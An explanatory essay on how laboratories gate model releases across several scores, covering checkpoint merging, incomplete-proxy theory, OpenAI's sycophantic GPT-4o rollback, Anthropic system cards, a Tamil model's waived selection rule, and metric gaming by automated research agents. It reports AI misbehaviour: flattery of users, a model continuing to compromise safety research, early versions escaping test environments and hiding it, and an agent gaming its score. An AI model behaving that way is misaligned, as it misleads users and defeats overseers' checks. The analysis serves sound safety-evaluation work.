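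GEPA used between about 2,400 and 7,100 rollouts on each of these four benchmarks, most of them for validation. *Understanding When Reflective Prompt and Skill Optimization Helps* (2026) adds that the method assumes validation gains help predict performance on unseen examples. That assumption is less reliable when the front is built from scores on single problems, because one lucky answer can keep a poor prompt in the pool.

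Applying the same idea to checkpoints would take much more compute. A new prompt takes one edit, but a new checkpoint takes further training, and a laboratory that keeps three parents has to divide its training budget among them. The set of parents can also grow quickly when the scores are unrelated.

### Models that take the weights as input

A developer can choose the weights for a weight-conditioned model when using it, and change them later without retraining. For each training example, the software draws random weights, such as 0.7 for reasoning and 0.3 for truthfulness, includes them in the model's input, and uses the same weights to calculate the reward for the response. The model learns to behave differently under different weights.

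One model then replaces many, but it has to learn all the trade-offs with the same capacity and training budget, so it may handle any one of them worse than a model trained for that trade-off alone. If the software combines the rewards with a weighted sum, training also cannot favour a balanced result on a non-convex front.

A gate for such a model requires much more testing. Four capabilities with weights in steps of 0.1 give 286 settings, and a model that refuses harmful requests at one setting may not refuse them at another. The laboratory could test only a few settings and block the rest. It should also stop users from setting the weight on refusal to zero, so it still has to choose a minimum for that weight before release.

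### Merging checkpoints that trade off

Sometimes a laboratory can make the trade-off smaller instead of deciding it. Merging combines several checkpoints into one by averaging their weights:

merged weights = α₁ × weights of checkpoint 1 + … + αₙ × weights of checkpoint *n*,

where the α's are not negative and add up to 1. The checkpoints must have the same architecture. The merged model's scores are not the average of the originals' scores, and can be higher or lower than all of them.

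In *If You Can't Use Them, Recycle Them*, Khalifa, Tan and colleagues merged 16 checkpoints of a model with 104 billion weights. Half came from fine-tuning on example answers and half from training on preferences. The fine-tuned checkpoints tended to be better at code and the preference-trained ones at following instructions, with a rank correlation of −0.35 between the two scores. A search program tried 50 sets of α's to find the highest plain average score on the chosen benchmarks. The table shows the search's result for three of those benchmarks.

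| Model | Code | Following instructions | School mathematics | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single checkpoint at code | 64.0 | 56.5 | 75.7 | 65.4 |
| Best single checkpoint at the other two | 56.8 | 72.0 | 81.0 | 69.9 |
| All 16, averaged equally | 62.4 | 68.2 | 79.5 | 70.0 |
| Merge found by the search | 63.6 | 71.9 | 80.9 | 72.1 |

The merge came within half a point of the best single checkpoint on every benchmark. If the second checkpoint were the incumbent, the merge would add 6.8 points in code and lose 0.1 on every other score. A dominance gate would reject it because of those losses, but a gate that had code as its primary objective and allowed even a small drop on the other scores would accept it. When the search balanced only code and multi-step reasoning, the merge scored 25.5 on reasoning, compared with 21.1 for the best single checkpoint, and was 0.8 points behind the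 best on code.

The search optimized the same benchmark scores that the table reports, so the best of its 50 merges probably scored well partly by luck. The results on two benchmarks outside the search are somewhat reassuring. The three-way merge scored 33.5 on a second coding test, slightly above the best single checkpoint's 32.9, but its conversation score was 8.21 out of 10, below the best single checkpoint's 8.50.

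Checkpoints that did badly alone could still be useful in a merge. One checkpoint, trained only on code, scored zero on multi-step reasoning because it answered every question with a program. It still had a weight of 0.09 in the best merge for code and reasoning, where an equal share would have been 0.06. A laboratory that plans to merge checkpoints should therefore keep those that fail its gate.

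Khalifa and colleagues estimate that the search needs at most 10% of the computing used for one round of fine-tuning and preference training. They count examples and ignore their length, so the true share would be higher if test responses are longer than training examples. They also leave out the computing used to train the 16 checkpoints, which is fair only if the laboratory already has them.

The plain average used in the search weights every score equally, which is itself a choice. *MAP* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2025; not the similarly named *MaP*) avoids this choice by returning a set of merges. It tests a sample of merges, fits a quadratic formula for each task that predicts the score from the merging coefficients, and searches the formulas for the Pareto front. The quadratic fit works because fine-tuning usually changes a model's weights only slightly. In the paper's image models,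 the total size of the changes was 1% to 2% of the total size of the original weights.

With eight models to merge, each formula has 45 unknown numbers, so the laboratory needs at least 45 tested merges to fit it. In one comparison on eight image tasks, the researchers tried to maximise accuracy on one task while keeping every other task at 65% or more of its specialist's accuracy. Testing combinations directly with the same budget found no merge that met this condition. Because the formulas are approximate, a laboratory should test any merge it selects before releasing it.

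Li and colleagues also offer a faster version that merges the models in pairs, then merges the results, and so on. For eight tasks it is about 250 times faster, but it does not produce the full front, and the developer has to state how much each task matters during the merging.

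## Gaming, missing measurements and overrides in practice

Candidate A passes a gate that checks only reasoning but fails one that also protects truthfulness. In that sense, adding a score makes a gate harder to game. But long training can still lower capabilities that none of the scores measure.

### Why omitted attributes fall

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, worked out when an incomplete objective must end in harm. In their model, a person cares about *L* attributes of the world but can give a robot an objective, called the proxy, that mentions only *J* of them, where *J* < *L*. The model assumes that:

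- the person's utility *U* rises whenever any attribute rises;
- the possible states are those with *C* ≤ 0, where *C* also rises with every attribute, so at the limit one attribute can rise only if another falls;
- each attribute has a lowest possible value;
- the robot keeps improving the proxy until it reaches the highest possible value, or without end if there is none.

If this process settles on one state, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest value. Otherwise the robot could improve the proxy further by lowering an omitted attribute a little and using the room this frees to raise an attribute that the proxy includes.

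The person may still gain overall. In the paper's example, a recommendation system has four attributes: advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is their sum. No attribute can fall below zero, and the sum of their squares cannot exceed 100. Suppose the attributes start at 1, 1, 7 and 7, for a utility of 16. If the proxy is the sum of the attributes it mentions, the system ends up as follows.

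| Attributes in the proxy | Final value of each | Final value of the rest | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Revenue, engagement | 7.1 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Revenue, engagement, diversity | 5.8 | 0 | 17.3 |
| All four | 5 | – | 20 |

With three attributes in the proxy, utility rises from 16 to 17.3 even though well-being drops from 7 to 0.

The main theorem identifies when the loss has no such limit. It proves that two statements are equivalent:

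1. For every utility level *u*, the set of possible states with a utility of at least *u* is compact, meaning closed and bounded.
2. For every *u*, every continuous proxy that rises with each attribute it mentions, and every omitted attribute, utility eventually falls to *u* or below, or keeps returning there, provided the omitted attribute's lowest possible value is low enough.

The first statement roughly means that going far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or bad. Diminishing returns can have this effect. Suppose two attributes satisfy *x* + *y* ≤ 0, utility is −*e*⁻ˣ − *e*⁻ʸ, and the proxy includes only *x*. Utility is −2 at (0, 0), −3.1 at (1, −1) and −20.1 at (3, −3), because each extra unit of *x* adds less utility and each extra unit taken from *y* lowers utility by more. If utility were simply *x* + *y*, the trade would leave utility unchanged and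 the theorem would not apply.

The theorem describes what happens when optimisation continues without limit, whereas a gate chooses among a few candidates from a finite training run. A model far from the limit can also improve on everything at once. So the result doesn't prove that a particular gate will fail, but it is a good reason to distrust long optimisation against a fixed, incomplete list. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) cites the result among works on limiting how strongly a system optimises its objective.

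### What extra scores repair

In the recommendation example, utility rises with each attribute added to the proxy. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also show that the harm disappears if the robot must leave every omitted attribute unchanged and the proxy values the others correctly. A non-inferiority margin similarly limits how far a measured capability can fall, but a laboratory cannot set a margin for a capability it has not thought of.

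Their other remedy is to keep changing the proxy. They define an attribute's sensitivity as the utility gained by raising it, per unit of the constraint used up. If the proxy contains the most sensitive attributes, and the robot never lowers an attribute without using the freed resources, small enough steps raise utility. The person then updates the proxy and continues. Combining both remedies, by trading only the most and least sensitive attributes at each step and holding the rest fixed, leads to the best possible state under further assumptions about the shapes of *U* and *C*.

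This supports reviewing the vector and its roles between rounds of development. However, the person in the model knows how much every attribute matters, including those outside the proxy, and a laboratory that has overlooked a capability lacks that knowledge.

A gate can also fail on a capability it measures, if training optimizes for the test instead of the capability. Anthropic's *Putting up Bumpers* proposes auditing a model with many largely independent tests and, when one finds a warning sign, returning to an earlier stage of fine-tuning and trying again. The essay acknowledges that each retry selects for models that evade the tests. It suggests that a full set of excellent tests might withstand thousands of retries, while two or three tests could fail after a handful.

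Using several tests helps more when their errors are independent. Suppose a test misses one bad model in ten, and a laboratory retrains until a model passes. If ten successive models are all bad and the test's misses are independent, there is a 65% chance that at least one passes. If each model must pass all three of three independent tests of the same quality, the chance is about 1%. But if all three tests rely on the same judge, they may miss the same models, and the chance could be close to 65% again. A laboratory should therefore prefer tests that can fail for different reasons, and keep at least some of them out of the training reward.

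### OpenAI's GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released a version of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, that had done well on most of its pre-release tests. It turned out to be sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial separately, including an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes the changes together weakened its main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

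OpenAI gave no weights, so this example uses invented numbers to show how this can happen. Suppose agreeing with a user's mistake loses 0.3 on the main reward and gains 0.5 on user feedback. If the main reward has a weight of 0.7 and user feedback 0.3, the total is −0.06 and training discourages agreement, but changing the weights to 0.6 and 0.4 raises the total to +0.02, so training encourages it.

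OpenAI had the following evidence when it decided to launch.

| Evidence | Result |
|---|---|
| Offline tests, including mathematics, coding, chat and personality | Generally good |
| A/B test, which gave the new version to a small number of users | Users seemed to like it |
| Hands-on testing by experts | Some felt that its behaviour was slightly off |
| Test for sycophancy | None in the launch process |

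The favourable A/B result was weaker evidence than it seemed. OpenAI's A/B tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, users' preferences and usage patterns, and the update had just trained the model on the same kind of ratings. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well in both training and the A/B tests. Testing it on more users would have measured their approval more precisely without revealing the problem.

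OpenAI also had researchers studying related problems, such as emotional reliance, but their work was not yet part of the launch process. OpenAI's tests for hallucination and deception mostly tracked progress and did not block launches.

The rollout finished on Friday 25 April. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and it changed the model's standing instructions that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. In its first explanation, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much focus on short-term feedback. Neither account includes an experiment that isolates the effect of the new reward, so the reward's exact contribution is uncertain.

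OpenAI then changed its launch rules. It said it would add sycophancy tests and treat problems with hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as reasons to block a launch. Imperfect measurements or testers' judgement could be enough to block one, even when A/B results were good. It also planned an optional trial phase for some updates. The sycophancy tests check for the fault OpenAI had already found, while testers' judgement and the trial phase could catch faults that no test covers. The new rules will also cause some false alarms. The expert testers had mostly worried about tone and style, and a rule that blocked every update that felt slightly off would block good ones too.

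### Release decisions in 2026

A laboratory may release a model that does worse than its predecessor on a safety measure. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Sonnet 5 rates the model's alignment risk, the risk from a model acting against its developers' intentions, as very low but higher than for previous Sonnet models. A strict dominance gate would have rejected the model, but a gate with a fixed limit, or a margin wide enough for the increase, could have accepted it.

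Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 relies on a comparison with Claude Fable 5, a more capable model that was already generally available. Anthropic had rated Fable 5's alignment risk as very low, and it found no new concerning alignment properties in Opus 5. Relying on the comparison avoids repeating the whole argument for each release, but any mistake in the assessment of Fable 5 carries over to Opus 5.

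Anthropic cited Claude Mythos Preview's large increase in capabilities as the reason for limiting it to a defensive cybersecurity programme with a small set of partners instead of releasing it generally. A release gate can therefore restrict who uses a model as well as accept or reject it.

Improvement across most metrics can also hide a decline on one. *Overview*, an outside summary of the Mythos Preview system card, reports that the model improved on nearly all of about 30 safety metrics, covering 2,300 sessions. But one test started the model partway through a task in which an AI had already taken small steps to compromise safety research. According to *excerpts and notes on mythos model card*, Mythos Preview was more than twice as likely as Claude Opus 4.6 to continue the attempt. An average over the 30 metrics would have given this result little weight.

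Anthropic also tests models before training ends. It ran dangerous-capability tests on two partly trained snapshots as well as the final one, according to its description quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *Claude Opus 4.6*. Early tests can reveal a problem while there is time to change the training, but they do not replace tests of the released weights, which may behave differently. Earlier versions of Mythos Preview escaped from test environments and hid what they had done much more often than the final version did.

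### Agaram's joint rule

A small project published a much more exact account of how it chose a checkpoint. Kumaresan, Madhusudhanan G and Kezendirane (2026), in *அகரம் / Agaram 2.5B*, describe a chat model for Tamil with 2.5 billion weights. Before the trial runs that settled the final training recipe, they wrote down a selection rule. To be eligible, a checkpoint had to meet all of these conditions:

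- its translation score was within one point of an earlier chat model's, both into and out of Tamil;
- it made no mistakes on 15 questions about its identity or 10 messages from users in distress;
- its tool-use score was no lower than the earlier model's.

The researchers would then choose the earliest eligible checkpoint within two points of the best chat score. The chat score is the number of usable replies to 100 prompts, averaged over three gradings by a language model.

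| Training step | Chat score | Conditions failed |
|---|---|---|
| 200 | 48.3 | Identity and distress |
| 300 | 38.7 | Identity and distress |
| 400 | 40.7 | Identity |
| 500 | 42.7 | Identity |
| 600 | 43.3 | Identity |
| 700 (released) | 46.0 | One identity question |
| 800 | 42.0 | The same question |
| 900 | 45.3 | The same question |
| 1,000 | 45.0 | The same question |
| 1,029 (final) | 42.7 | The same question |

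No checkpoint was eligible. From step 700 on, each one failed only question I06, in which a user falsely claims that Agaram said earlier that it was Google's Gemma model. Agaram accepted the claim. The researchers waived that question and applied the rest of the rule, which selected step 700.

A second joint rule also failed. It required a net preference of at least 10 points for the chosen checkpoint over two earlier models, with a 95% interval entirely above zero. Net preference is the percentage of judgements favouring the new model minus the percentage favouring the old one. The comparisons used 100 prompts that the researchers had kept sealed until they chose the checkpoint.

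| Compared with | Net preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| The earlier chat model, used in a public preview | +30 points | +14.5 to +45.0 |
| A later, unreleased model | +3 points | −12.5 to +18.5 |

The first author released step 700 anyway. The unreleased model was about as good at chat but scored much lower on translating English into Tamil (47.6 compared with 56.9), so there was a reasonable case for step 700. The plan had called for 200 sealed prompts, but the first author had time to write only 100, which made a clear preference harder to establish.

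The released model still accepts the false claim about Gemma. It also complies with some harmful requests, which is a more serious fault, and the selection rule had no separate condition for refusing them. When a user who wanted to take files from a work laptop asked how to disable its security logging, the model agreed and listed invented steps. It also agreed to help a user cheat in an exam. Waiving I06 did not cause these failures, and enforcing it would not necessarily have prevented them.

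### Waiving a condition after seeing the results

There were good practical reasons for the waiver. The fault was narrow, and the earlier chat model had failed seven identity questions. Every late checkpoint failed I06, so choosing another one would not have helped. Step 700 would have met the identity condition if the rule had compared its score with the earlier model's instead of requiring a perfect score. Requiring a perfect score on 15 questions also rejects some good models by chance, just as a gate that tests ten protected capabilities does.

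Chance is a poor explanation, though, because the same failure appeared at every late checkpoint and persisted through training that included conversations about the model's identity. A condition will often look unimportant when it is the only one blocking an otherwise attractive release. If the laboratory can drop it at that point, the gate only rules out candidates that nobody wanted to release. Replacing "no failures" with "at most one failure" after seeing one failure would also waive the condition.

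I think the waiver was defensible for a research model, mainly because Kumaresan and colleagues disclosed it and listed the remaining fault among the model's limitations. They also named four other departures from their plans, including the release after the second rule failed. Waiving the distress condition would be much harder to defend, because a failure there could hurt someone who never agreed to the risk.

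A laboratory can make waivers less arbitrary by deciding in advance which conditions allow them. It should also rerun the rule without the waived condition, as this project did, instead of choosing freely among the candidates. The condition should apply again for the next release unless someone shows that the test was faulty.

### Metric fixation in automated research

A program that proposes and tests changes by itself can exploit a missing measurement many times before anyone checks. *AutoResearch at Production Scale* (Chandran, Kim and colleagues, 2026) describes twelve weeks of such research on Amazon's book recommendations. A language model edited training code or settings, ran the experiment and kept changes that improved a score.

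One of their two systems sorted books into clusters at several levels of detail. The main score, weighted coherence, measured how similar the books in each cluster were:

0.5 × level 1 + 0.3 × level 2 + 0.2 × level 3.

The agent found that it could raise this score by allowing more clusters, because smaller clusters contain more similar books. Many clusters at the deeper levels then shrank to a single book, which made them useless for browsing. The agent had found a legitimate way to get a high score for a bad result, without tampering with the scoring program, which it could not edit.

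Chandran and colleagues limited the number of levels and added a measure of cluster usability, which gave them three criteria: coherence, consistency of genre within clusters, and median cluster size. Across 15 runs and more than 150 experiments, no run met all three. They conclude that the conflict between the criteria is structural. They may well be right, but the search does not prove that no solution exists, because the agent still had a single optimisation target and sometimes repeated failed experiments.

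They also tried three general remedies:

- reporting several metrics to the agent;
- explaining in its instructions why each metric mattered;
- having people check the results between runs.

These reduced the problem, but the agent never checked whether it had the right metric. The researchers eventually dealt with the conflict by designing a processing step outside the model.

Chandran and colleagues say that their other system could not show metric fixation because it had only one score, the share of customers' next purchases that appeared among six recommendations. I disagree, because fixation can still happen with one score, though it is harder to detect. The hand-built version of that system left out about 83% of the books in the wider catalogue, a gap the score did not measure. The agent found the gap only because it had access to other statistics, and it then added a way to cover the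 missing books.

*AutoSOTA* (Li, Shao et al., 2026) describes a system that tries to improve published AI methods. Under its rules, an improvement in the main metric must not come with a significant loss on other reported metrics, and the system must report all these metrics after every attempt. Other rules forbid changing the evaluation script, inventing outputs or training on test data. Li and colleagues added these restrictions because invalid gains were more common in early experiments than they had expected.

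The system checks proposed changes against the rules before running them, but language models do much of the checking, and the rule on trade-offs does not define a significant loss. The main results show improvements for 105 methods on only one metric each, so readers cannot tell from them whether other scores fell. A gate with a numerical margin for each score would make the trade-off rule easier to enforce and verify.

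### Costly tests and changing tests

The most thorough evaluations take too much time and work to repeat for every checkpoint. Bowman (2025), in *Lessons Learned from the First Misalignment Safety Case*, says that Anthropic's first report on sabotage risk took six months and needed information from hundreds of people. A laboratory can run quick tests often and save the thorough evaluations for release candidates, but the results of the quick tests then determine which candidates get a thorough evaluation. Testing a few rejected candidates in full would show whether the quick tests are screening out good ones.

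Testing limits can also cause rejections unrelated to quality. In one of Amazon's runs, 11 of 30 experiments failed because the scoring program could not process their output within ten minutes. The gate's record should distinguish these timeouts from low scores, because the remedy is a faster scoring program or a longer time limit.

Tests also change over time, which can make two scores with the same name incomparable. Anthropic revised its system card for Claude Opus 4.6 after finding leaked benchmark answers. It blocked the leaks and reran the affected problems, and 8 of 11 answers remained correct. In its system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Fable 5, Anthropic (2026) corrected the description of another benchmark, which had included a grading change not yet used in the runs behind the published scores. A later model tested with the new grading could seem better or worse only because the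 grading had changed.

A model's score can change even when the model and the judge stay the same. In the Agaram project, the same judge graded one set of 100 replies four times and found 57, 46, 49 and 52 of them usable. The judge also saw several models' replies together, so a model's score depended partly on which others were in the group. Kumaresan and colleagues therefore compared models only within one group and averaged several gradings. For similar reasons, a laboratory that changes a test should rerun the incumbent model on the new version.

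### Who may set a margin or override a gate

The people who train a candidate usually know most about it, but they also have the strongest reason to want it released. In the Agaram project, the first author wrote the sealed prompts, chose the training mixture and made the final release decision. A team of three can hardly avoid this overlap of roles, but it can set its rules in advance and publish its departures from them so that readers can judge the decision.

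A larger laboratory can separate these jobs. Bowman, Wagner and colleagues (2025) published *Anthropic's Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* alongside an internal review and an independent one by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. Outside reviewers can expose a weak argument, but they only restrain a release if they can delay it or the laboratory has agreed to answer their objections first.

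People outside the training team should also help set the margins. Engineers can estimate how much a truthfulness score varies by chance, but they can't determine from that estimate how much truthfulness users should lose in exchange for better reasoning. Someone responsible for the product's effects on users should set that limit before the results arrive. An automated researcher should not be able to change it, just as Amazon's agent could not edit its own scoring program.

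Overriding a gate to block a candidate should be easier than overriding it to accept one. If testers block a good update, users keep the current model for longer, whereas a bad update can reach millions of people before the laboratory withdraws it. The laboratory could let a small group of testers pause a release for a fixed period while others investigate. Releasing a candidate that failed a condition could require written approval from someone outside the training team, with the failed result attached.

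This asymmetry is less attractive when the current model is causing harm. If that model has a dangerous fault, and the candidate fixes it but scores two points lower on tool use, waiting for approval could be worse than releasing the candidate. The laboratory should therefore agree on an emergency procedure in advance. The first option to consider is usually restoring an earlier version, as OpenAI did with GPT-4o.
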